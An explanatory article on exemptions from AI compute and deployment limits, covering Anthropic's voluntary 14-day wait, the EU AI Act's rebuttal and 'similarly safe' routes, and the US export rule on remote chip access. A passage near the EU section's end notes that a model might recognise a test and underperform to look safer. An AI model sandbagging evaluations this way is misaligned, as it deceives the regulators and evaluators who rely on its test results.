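# Exemptions from AI compute and deployment limits: how safety and efficiency claims are verified

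## What counts as an exemption from a limit on AI compute or deployment?

An exemption from an AI limit is a rule or decision that frees a developer, a model or a use from a restriction that binds others. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, included a small exemption in a limit it set for itself on 30 November 2026. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at developing upcoming models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The wait covers only that research, so safety work is exempt.

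It can be hard to decide which research counts as safety work. A team that uses the new model to build a better monitoring tool is doing safety work, but the same tool may make the next model easier to train. Under a voluntary promise, the company decides such cases itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has had an agreement since October 2026 to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices from outside, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But an outside reviewer has less power than the company that decides what qualifies. The same problem arises whenever a government or company limits AI by computing power or by release, because nearly every such limit exempts someone.

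### Thresholds, caps and deployment limits

Governments began to include computing power, or compute, in AI rules in October 2023, when US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above a set size. The European Union's AI Act followed in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three practical reasons why regulators focus on compute. Outsiders can detect training runs because they need physical facilities and a great deal of electricity, governments can withhold advanced chips, and computation can be counted.

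The AI Act and the American order both measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, and the American order set one at 10²⁶. Both figures are totals for a model's training. US export controls instead measure the power of the hardware, in total processing performance (TPP). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that twelve million TPP is the combined power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, at about 16,000 TPP each.

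A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which extra legal duties apply. Crossing it is legal. A developer whose model passes the European threshold may keep training and selling it, but the model then counts as a systemic-risk model, so the developer must assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents.

A compute cap is a limit on the computation or computing power a party may use without permission. Under the US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give more than 12 million TPP to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under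 the cap by spreading chips over several sites. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the rule because companies that could not buy the chips could still rent them. Its stated aim was to stop them from getting access through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

A deployment limit restricts the release of an AI system, who may use it, or how many units may be in use. Anthropic imposed one on itself by pausing the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the pause on the same day as the 14-day wait. Under an older limit in American vehicle law, a carmaker needs an exemption to sell cars that do not meet every federal safety standard, such as some driverless designs. The exemption covers only a limited number of vehicles a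 year.

Few AI laws set a hard cap. If a regulator wrongly exempts a model from a threshold, it loses the tests and reports that the threshold would have required, but the model would have existed anyway, whereas a buyer wrongly exempted from a cap gets computing power that the cap would have denied it.

The literature does not consistently distinguish thresholds from caps. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and puts whoever is above it under more scrutiny. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which surveys proposals for international agreements, uses the term for something much closer to a cap. Its compute threshold is the quantity above which a party could violate the treaty, and every collection of AI chips above that quantity must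 be monitored.

### Five kinds of exemption

The names of exemptions are no more reliable. The November export rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and spares buyers with American headquarters. Three law firms describe that one clause as an exemption (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)), an exclusion (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)) and an exception (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). It is more useful to sort exemptions by what the claimant has to show:

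- Exclusion from scope: the rule never reaches the developer or model. California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, drew its line at a training cost of $100 million and left cheaper models alone.
- Rebuttable presumption: the law assumes something unless the party concerned proves otherwise. The AI Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and the developer may argue that its own model poses no systemic risk.
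- Licence exception: a transaction of a described class goes ahead without the permit that others need, as with the American-headquartered buyers, who remain exempt on condition of monthly reports.
- Exemption by purpose: the same chips are free for one use and restricted for another. The export rule's licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what online shops and social networks put in front of people.
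- Lighter duties for a model shown to be as safe as another: the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer do without some outside testing if its new model is similarly safe or safer than one that has already gone through a full assessment.

These exemptions require very different evidence. Training cost can be checked in the accounts, but showing equal safety means comparing two systems that nobody fully understands, and the result depends on which tests the developer runs. Purpose can change the day after the exemption begins, and the export rule covers such changes. According to National Law Review, if a foreign data centre later uses hardware it already owns to serve a restricted customer, the operator needs authorisation at that point.

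### The ladder of checking

Any of the five kinds of exemption can rest on anything from a bare statement to permanent inspection, with increasingly strict checks in between. These levels differ in who bears the burden of proof and what happens if nobody acts.

The lowest rung is self-certification, an exemption that takes effect on the claimant's own statement, without prior approval. The burden is on the authority to find and disprove false claims, and if nobody acts, the exemption stands. Much AI regulation works this way in practice, including rules that look stricter on paper. Ansari finds that the EU, American and British approaches have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. Bommasani and colleagues point to a New York AI rule that left companies to judge whether it applied to them. The result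 was widespread "null compliance", in which companies published nothing and outsiders could not tell whether they were breaking the rule or had decided that it didn't apply to them.

Notification adds a duty to tell the authority about the exemption. The claimant has to put its facts on record, which makes a lie easier to trace later, but the exemption continues unless the authority objects. The monthly reports under the export rule are an example. A regulator with few staff and many notices may achieve little more through notification than it would through self-certification.

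Under prior approval, the claimant must persuade the authority before acting and cannot proceed if the authority doesn't answer. BIS will review licence applications for data centres above the cap case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Operators that already serve restricted customers must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule's effective date, so a slow decision hurts the applicant. Four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would have an authority approve training runs in advance.

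A regulator can also shift the burden without moving up the ladder. The export rule binds only suppliers that know about a restricted customer, and its drafters saw that this could reward suppliers that never ask. Katten explains that if a data centre refuses to hand over information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

Prior approval does not by itself give the authority new information, because the authority may be relying on the claimant's own figures. An independent assessor, a person or body outside the developer, is meant to fill this gap by checking the claim. The developer has to convince the assessor, often with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the assessor issues no report, the effect depends on whether anyone has the power to stop a release. *We Must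 Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation with testing and auditing among its five principles. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that government agencies or licensed private bodies would do the testing, and that regulators could block commercial releases as well as training and use inside the company. Under such a law, a missing report would presumably delay the model. Under a voluntary arrangement like METR's with Anthropic, the assessor has no regulator to back it up.

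An assessment can be out of date within weeks. Under continuous monitoring, an exemption lasts only while fresh evidence supports it, so the burden of proof stays with the claimant. The mildest form is the embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with access inside a company similar to an employee's. Amodei also wants this written into law. The eight treaty proposals are stricter. Seven include on-site inspectors, and five include tamper-proof cameras.

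An exemption of this kind continues if inspectors stop checking, whereas a metered chip would end it by default. Ansari describes a design in which small security blocks on the chip hold a usage allowance that falls with each authorised computation, so the chip stops unless its licence is renewed. Nobody has a working prototype. He cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, then another 4 years before enough such chips are in use.

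### Two errors, and why regulators exempt anyone

At every level, a regulator can err by exempting a dangerous system or by refusing a harmless one. If the evidence gives a system probability *p* of being dangerous, a wrong exemption does harm *D*, and a wrong refusal does harm *R*, then exempting the system makes sense only if *p* × *D* is less than (1 − *p*) × *R*, or equivalently if *p* is below *R* / (*R* + *D*). For example, if a wrong exemption does 99 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the regulator should refuse any system whose probability of being dangerous is above 1 per cent.

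Nobody knows *D* for a frontier model, and *p* is usually a judgement, so the formula can't be used to decide a real application. It does show why the ladder matters, because with the same evidence a stricter cut-off reduces wrong exemptions only by adding wrong refusals, while better evidence can reduce both. People also notice wrong refusals sooner than wrong exemptions. A company that loses a licence complains immediately and provides figures, while a dangerous system with an exemption looks like all the other exempt systems until it causes harm.

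One reason for exemptions is that thresholds spare small firms costs they cannot afford and let officials concentrate on fewer cases. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of US labour law, which exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping. Exemptions can also serve as rewards. The same paper suggests that a developer that tests a model sufficiently before release and publishes a summary of the results might be excused from some mandatory incident reporting afterwards.

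The larger reason for exemptions is that compute is only a proxy for risk. Text, image and video models need very different amounts of it. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, keeps improving, so a threshold that once caught only the strongest models becomes outdated. Developers also shift computation from training to answering, and train small models on the output of large ones, which makes compute harder to count. And training compute doesn't show who will use a model or for what. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as an easy first filter for choosing which developers to examine more closely. Such a filter will catch some harmless models, which an exemption can release from the limit, but exemptions don't help with dangerous models below the threshold.

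An exemption for small companies could excuse developers that matter, such as DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built a hugely influential model, while still covering big firms from other industries that are only trying AI out. Test results and numbers of users are more closely related to the actual danger, but they become available later. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model only once it exists and learn how many people use it only after release. An exemption based on good test results therefore comes too late to excuse anyone from duties during training.

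The most ambitious option in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project in August 2026, would limit risk directly instead of using compute as a proxy. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would hold it below a ceiling, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company could then earn room to advance by using safer but less efficient methods, which a plain compute limit does nothing to encourage. The paper lists three problems with this option: the estimates are subjective, companies will pressure the assessors, and a hostile government could use the process to punish a firm it dislikes, whereas a compute limit applies to all frontier companies alike. These problems are a real argument for keeping a crude compute limit, even one that misclassifies some models.

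### The regimes and their status in December 2026

| Regime | Limit | Main way out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute threshold: 10²⁵ FLOP | Rebuttable presumption | In force |
| US export rule on remote access | Compute cap: 12 million TPP for restricted customers | Licence; exemption by purpose | In force since 19 November 2026; comments open until 19 January 2027 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licensing of advanced chips | Licence exceptions | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
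| US Executive Order 14110 | Compute threshold: 10²⁶ FLOP | Exclusion from scope | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Threshold by training cost: $100 million | Exclusion from scope | Bill, vetoed 2024 |
| US vehicle-safety exemptions | Deployment limit: vehicles per year | Showing of equal safety, among other grounds | In force |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Limit on using new models to develop the next | Exemption by purpose | Voluntary; announced 30 November 2026 |
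| Anthropic's release pause | Deployment limit on new frontier models | Covers general release only | Voluntary |
| Amodei's legislative outline | Mandatory tests; a wait of 60 to 90 days | Approval after testing | Proposal, November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project's options | Limits on compute, on models used for AI research, or on risk | Possible carve-outs for safety research | Proposal, August 2026 |
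| Treaty proposals | Mostly compute caps | Prior approval in four of eight | Proposals |

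## How can a model above the EU compute threshold avoid the stricter duties?

A developer whose model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP can try to avoid or reduce the stricter duties in three ways. It can argue that the model is not general-purpose, in which case the threshold never applied. It can notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Or it can accept that the stricter duties apply but claim a lighter assessment under the EU's code of practice, on the grounds that the model is no more dangerous than an earlier one. Only the second route needs the Commission's approval before it takes effect. The developer decides for itself whether it qualifies for the other two, and the Commission has to catch any mistakes afterwards.

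### The presumption and the two-week notice

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which put it in the stricter class. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as at 27 July 2026, still has the threshold that legislators chose in 2024. By then the Digital Omnibus on AI had amended other parts of the Act, but not this article. The article requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when better algorithms or hardware have made it out of date.

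High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve, while the compute threshold stays fixed. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter raised this problem in a July 2025 statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider updating the threshold and to set up a fast, reliable way to contest the presumption.

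To contest the stricter duties, the provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) must first notify the Commission. Article 52 requires this notice within two weeks of the model's meeting the threshold, or of the provider's learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power before a large training run, so under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they are expected to estimate the total beforehand and give notice then if the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP. The notice must state the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describe the method behind it. A company whose estimate is below the threshold should keep tracking its compute use in case the total rises.

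If a provider does not notify the Commission about its model, the Commission can designate it as a systemic-risk model and fine the company. The stricter duties then apply from the day the model met the condition rather than the day of the decision.

### What the provider must prove

The provider may attach to its notice "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which shows no amendment from July 2026 either, mentions no later chance to rebut the presumption. A company that gives notice before training has no model to test, so the Commission accepts forecasts as well as results. A provider can submit expected scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and can derive them from scaling analyses, which predict a large model's performance from that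 of smaller ones.

The Commission strongly advises providers to submit more than benchmark scores, including the model's architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, how the data was selected and processed, the training techniques, the kinds of input and output, the tools the model will use, and its context length (how much material it can handle at once). The Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a worldwide pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025, and according to JRC (2025), their work on categorising models informed the guidelines. The guidelines don't require a particular benchmark or set a score below which a model is considered safe.

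The provider bears the burden of proof. The European Commission will ask whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so a close case should go against the provider. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and considers how far its training compute exceeds the threshold.

A provider can argue either that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or that the model has them but poses no systemic risk. The first argument is enough if it succeeds, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to such capabilities. The Commission has ruled that a provider cannot base the second argument on safety measures, whether in place or only planned. A model that refuses to help with weapons still poses the risk, so its provider must keep assessing and mitigating that risk, and the refusals count towards that duty.

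The rule on mitigations is sensible, because users can sometimes get round a refusal, and a company exempted because of its filter would no longer have the stricter tier's duty to keep the filter working. But the rule makes the second argument hard to use. The guidelines give no example of a highly capable model that would qualify this way, and it is hard to think of one that doesn't depend on some kind of safeguard.

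The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company could therefore challenge the treatment of mitigations in court. Until one does, the Commission will enforce the Act as the guidelines describe.

Filing a claim doesn't suspend the stricter duties. They apply from the time the model meets the condition and, if the Commission accepts the claim, end when it informs the provider. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider must comply while it waits. A company that has signed the code must, for example, complete its safety framework, which describes how it assesses and controls systemic risks, within four weeks of notifying the Commission. Providers therefore can't gain time by filing a weak claim. A good claim is also worth less, because the provider may have done much of the work by the time the Commission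 answers.

Before refusing, the Commission must send the provider a draft of the decision, hear its reply and let it see the file. It must give reasons whichever way it decides. After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if it emerges that the Commission relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then turn the acceptance into a refusal.

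### Designation, and the lack of any published case

Even if a rebuttal succeeds, the Commission may later designate the model as subject to the stricter duties, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts (the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). The panel supports the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

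The designation criteria in Annex XIII, as adopted in 2024, cover the model's size, data, compute, inputs and outputs, benchmark results, and reach, measured by its number of business and individual users. A model with mediocre benchmark scores could therefore be placed in the stricter class because much of the European economy uses it, and its provider's successful rebuttal of the presumption on capability would not prevent this.

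The provider of a designated model can ask for reassessment once six months have passed since the designation, but must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. On a plain reading, a provider that held back a favourable test result before the designation can't rely on it later. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

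No rebuttal had become public by December 2026, whether filed, accepted or refused. A provider may still have filed one, since Article 52 doesn't require anyone to publish the arguments or the decision. It does require the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secrets, but no official list was publicly known by then either. Without a list, outsiders can't notice that a large model is missing and ask why, or distinguish a model that the Commission has exempted from one whose provider never notified it. This is much the same problem as "null compliance" under New York's rule. Because no decisions are public, nobody outside the Commission knows how much evidence it takes to call the presumption "manifestly" into question.

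### A protein or weather model at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A company that spends 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a weather model and argues that the model lacks dangerous general capabilities may not need Article 52, because the presumption covers only general-purpose models. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that produces only maps of wind and temperature does not meet the second condition. The Commission's examples of models outside the rules include a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, provided that it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and the reasoning does not depend on the compute being that low. A model that generates text is also outside the rules if it can only transcribe speech.

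This route is easier than a rebuttal and is checked less strictly. The company in effect certifies its own exemption, because it doesn't have to notify the Commission, which may never learn of the model. But if the company has misjudged the model, it has also missed the two-week notification deadline, so it would be wise to keep test results showing how little else the model can do.

A protein model could be harder to classify. Suppose the company has trained it on research papers as well as protein sequences, so that biologists can give it instructions in English and read its explanations. It now generates text, and its training took 200 times the compute in the Commission's test for general-purpose models. Unless the company can show that the model's abilities are narrow, it should notify the Commission and argue that those abilities fall short of those of the most advanced models.

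The provider's best evidence would be that its model scores far below the leading ones on tests of reasoning, coding, planning and tool use. It would also need to explain the gap, for instance by showing that most of the training data consisted of protein sequences, so the compute added little general skill. The low scores would be more convincing if testers had tried hard to draw out hidden abilities and failed. The provider's case would also be slightly stronger because the model used only twice the threshold compute.

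General tests aren't enough for this model, though, because a system can be poor at coding and excellent at designing proteins. The code requires every signatory to assess systemic risks that include help with biological weapons. If the model designs proteins better than any frontier model does, the company has to show why that ability isn't a high-impact capability. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines settle how to treat a model that leads on a dangerous task but trails on most others. A cautious official would refuse the exemption and could justify the refusal because the company bears the burden of proof.

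Several other arguments should fail, including that a filter blocks requests for toxins, that the company serves only vetted laboratories, or that it will add safeguards before launch. The European Commission counts filtering and staged access as safety mitigations in the code, and the guidelines exclude both existing and planned mitigations. It also would not be enough to say that the company built the model for medicine, because the Commission considers what the model can do.

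It is less clear how the rules treat filtered training data. For example, the company might have removed every sequence from dangerous viruses before training. The code lists such filtering as a mitigation, but the guidelines list data curation among the facts that bear on a model's capabilities. The sensible reading is that the company has to demonstrate that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and that filtering alone doesn't prove this. The company should therefore test whether the finished model can design such sequences, and whether a little extra training on the removed data would give it that ability.

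### Lighter assessment for a "similarly safe or safer" model

A company with a model near the frontier has little chance of rebutting the presumption, but it may get a smaller relief from the code of practice, a voluntary way of complying with the Act. Under the code's safety chapter, a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one remains a systemic-risk model, with the accompanying duties. The relief is mainly that the provider need not involve outsiders. The claim applies to one risk at a time, so a model might qualify for cyberattacks but not for manipulation.

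The provider first needs a safe reference model to compare its model with. The reference model must either have gone through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, with the report received by the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. The provider must also know enough about the reference model, including its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for the provider's own models, but for another company's model only if the provider has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

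The July 2025 date allows reference models that nobody has assessed under the code. Its effect is limited because the new model must not be appreciably more capable than its reference. The drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the most advanced models of that time. A frontier model of late 2026 would outscore all three, so the date mostly helps smaller and cheaper models.

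To show similarity, the provider must meet three conditions:

- It has gone through the code's process for identifying risks and foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on quick benchmarks of both general ability and abilities specific to the risk. The provider may disregard a minor increase in capability if the risk does not materially rise.
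- It knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk has grown.

The provider must add a safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. The code leaves open the statistical question of how large a difference the tests could miss. Safeguards matter here, unlike in a rebuttal, so a model with the same abilities as its reference but weaker refusals could fail the third condition.

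Permitted minor increases in capability could add up. If each new model served as the reference for the next, ten successive gains of 2 per cent would make the last about 22 per cent more capable than the first, though each step would look minor. The code seems to guard against this by requiring a reference model to have completed the full assessment, and it treats a model whose provider relied on the relief as having completed only part of it. But the code doesn't expressly forbid such chains, and a provider could argue that the reduced assessment was the full one for its model.

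The main relief is from the code's normal requirement that qualified external evaluators test the model in addition to the company's own staff. A provider may skip external evaluation for a given risk if its model is similarly safe or safer. It may also do so if it searched early enough for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

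The exception for failed searches does not depend on the model's safety, so even the most capable model on the market could qualify. Companies will be able to use the exception more often when good evaluators are scarce. Evaluators must have expertise in the particular risk, secure systems and a willingness to keep commercial secrets, and for some risks very few candidates may meet these requirements. The only safeguard is an allowance for uncertainty that the provider sets itself.

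The provider of a similarly safe model is excused from other duties. It need not give outside researchers free access to the model after release to study the risk in question. It can skip the report update that the code otherwise requires every six months for the provider's most capable models, if the new model is similarly safe for every risk identified. It also need not publish a summary of the report. A model is separately exempt from the code's security measures if it is less capable than one anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

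The provider must justify its use of the relief in the report it sends to the AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market. It doesn't have to wait for an answer, so this level of checking is notification. If the reference model later loses its status as safe, the provider has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. The new model can stay on the market in the meantime unless something else requires its withdrawal.

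### Checking, fines and the provider's own tests

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to check what providers tell it about general-purpose models. It can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and, under Article 101, fine providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €300 million. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to the market.

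Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, the European Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learns in training) and every level of access that the company's employees have. It can make the company switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests, so that the company can't study them. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing, and must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there is a risk of serious damage and it has provisionally found that the company has broken the Act.

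A provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Commission has five years to impose the fine, starting from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. Investigative steps restart this period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The time limit matters for exemptions because a false claim may be discovered only when a model causes harm.

The AI Office used its powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and independent external evaluations, and a provider that had used no such evaluations would have to explain why in its answer. The Commission has not publicly identified the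 recipients of these requests. According to Mondaq, an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information it gets is insufficient. The guidelines mention only the possible loss of the exemption as a consequence of a misleading rebuttal.

Even with these powers, the evidence in both procedures comes mainly from the provider's own tests. The company chooses the benchmarks, decides how hard to push the model and writes up the results. These could mislead without any dishonesty by the company, if it is too optimistic about which tests matter or if the model recognises a test and underperforms, which would make it look closer to its reference than it is. The code requires evaluators to minimise the risk of such underperformance, and providers to submit at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant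 evaluation. But the company's own staff have to follow these rules, and the "similarly safe" relief removes the outside evaluator who might notice a breach.

The Commission's inspection powers partly address this problem, because a provider that knows officials may rerun its tests has a reason to report them honestly. That reason is stronger if officials rerun tests often. In their July 2025 statement, the drafters of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that its staff were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow developments in frontier AI. The AI Office is also looking for better outside evidence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluators. The workshop's questions include how much access evaluators should have, who should grade them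 and when a company may redact their findings. So far this is a consultation, and it does not change the conditions for either exemption.

A provider seeking a rebuttal under Article 52 bears the burden of proof, which is a better answer to the criticism than inspection. The Commission can refuse without running its own tests if it finds the provider's tests unconvincing, and the model then stays in the stricter class. The code's "similarly safe" relief lacks this protection because it takes effect without a decision. To challenge it, the AI Office must read the justification, doubt it and use its powers, perhaps after the model is already on sale. The criticism therefore applies much more strongly to the code than to Article 52.

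## What exceptions do US export rules make to their limits on computing power?

US export rules let some foreign data centres give Chinese companies more computing power than the November 2026 cap allows. The main exception covers recommender systems, and a supplier claims it by filing a report, without waiting for approval. The same rule exempts American buyers in five countries from a separate licence requirement. It also removed most of an older exception that let chip factories vouch for their own customers' chips. These exceptions all depend on who the customer is, who owns it or what it does with the chips, and BIS learns most of that from the companies that benefit.

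### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022 to hold back the country's military modernisation, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A year later, BIS added a measure called total processing performance (TPP) to the rules. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the rules use the highest value.

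An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the 12 million TPP allowance. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives the same number and calls it a very small cluster. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the allowance.

A customer with 760 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, would need a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A Chinese company that stays under the American cap could therefore train a model above the EU threshold, but its rivals would have newer models by the time it finished.

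### Which customers stay under the cap

The cap applies to the computing power a data centre provides to restricted customers, whatever the size of the site. An operator with 50,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without needing a licence under the new control. Katten lists 24 restricted countries besides Macau, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, though the rule is mainly about China.

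Law firms describe the counting differently when a data centre has several such customers. Katten advises operators to track each customer group against the cap. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the total as the access that restricted companies receive, which suggests adding the customers together. Ten unrelated Chinese tenants with 700 H100s each would all be under the cap if counted separately, but their total would be more than nine times the cap.

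Linked sites count as one if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster notes that a digital link is enough. An operator could respond by running several unconnected sites, each giving the same Chinese company just under 12 million TPP. These sites would be little use for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. They would work much better for serving a finished model to the public, since each site can answer its own users.

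The cap still applies when a customer rents through a middleman, if the supplier has reason to know about the arrangement. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers customers outside the restricted countries that train models for a Chinese company, take part in the training or provide models to that company. The last category is broad and seems to include a Singaporean firm that sells access to its own chatbot to a company in Shanghai.

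A data centre under the cap may still need a licence. BIS maintains that an older rule already required one when a restricted company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's total compute. On that reading, a site that rents all of its 500 H100s to one Chinese company needs a licence, although it is well under 12 million TPP.

Many operators will dispute this. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting, and that BIS is in effect applying its new position to past conduct. According to WilmerHale, BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules. BIS had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access but has not become law. If a court decided that BIS lacks this power, data centres could serve Chinese customers above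 the cap without needing an exception.

The new control also leaves out data centres inside the United States. ChinaTalk notes that it doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, though the newsletter expects BIS to address this. The omission may follow from how export law works, since the chips never leave the country and BIS's stated concern was data centres in third countries.

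### The deadline for existing data centres

Data centres that were already serving restricted customers above the cap are in effect temporarily exempt. They must hold a licence by 17 February 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), and an application still pending on that date does not meet the requirement as written. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year and has not stated what factors it will use to decide them. Operators therefore can't know in advance what evidence will be enough.

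It is also unclear what happens to an operator that misses the deadline. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that such operators will "face future export restrictions", which seems to mean that their next delivery of chips could be restricted. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that these licences would lift. A data centre that already has all the chips it needs might risk operating past the deadline.

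Shipments had a shorter grace period. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that chips already aboard a carrier on 19 November can travel under the old rules if they arrive by 21 December. For later shipments made without a licence, the supplier must tell the recipient in writing that serving restricted customers above the cap will need BIS's permission, and must keep a record of that notice. The record makes it harder for the recipient to claim later that it didn't know.

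### American buyers in the five countries

The exception for American buyers removes only the licence that advanced chips now need for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to forbidden users. The cap still applies to these buyers. For example, an American cloud company can bring 10,000 chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one before it rents chips totalling more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

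The exporter must report each month's sales to BIS by the first business day of the next month, and the first reports were due on 1 December 2026. According to National Law Review, each report covers the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS can check most of this. Company records usually show where a parent has its headquarters, and officials can add up the reports to see how many chips a buyer has taken into each country. But the reports cover only the sale, so they don't show who is renting the chips six months later.

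A buyer qualifies if it has an American headquarters or an American parent, so on a plain reading a US-based subsidiary of a Chinese group would qualify. But the older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies would still apply to it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement applies even to buyers outside China.

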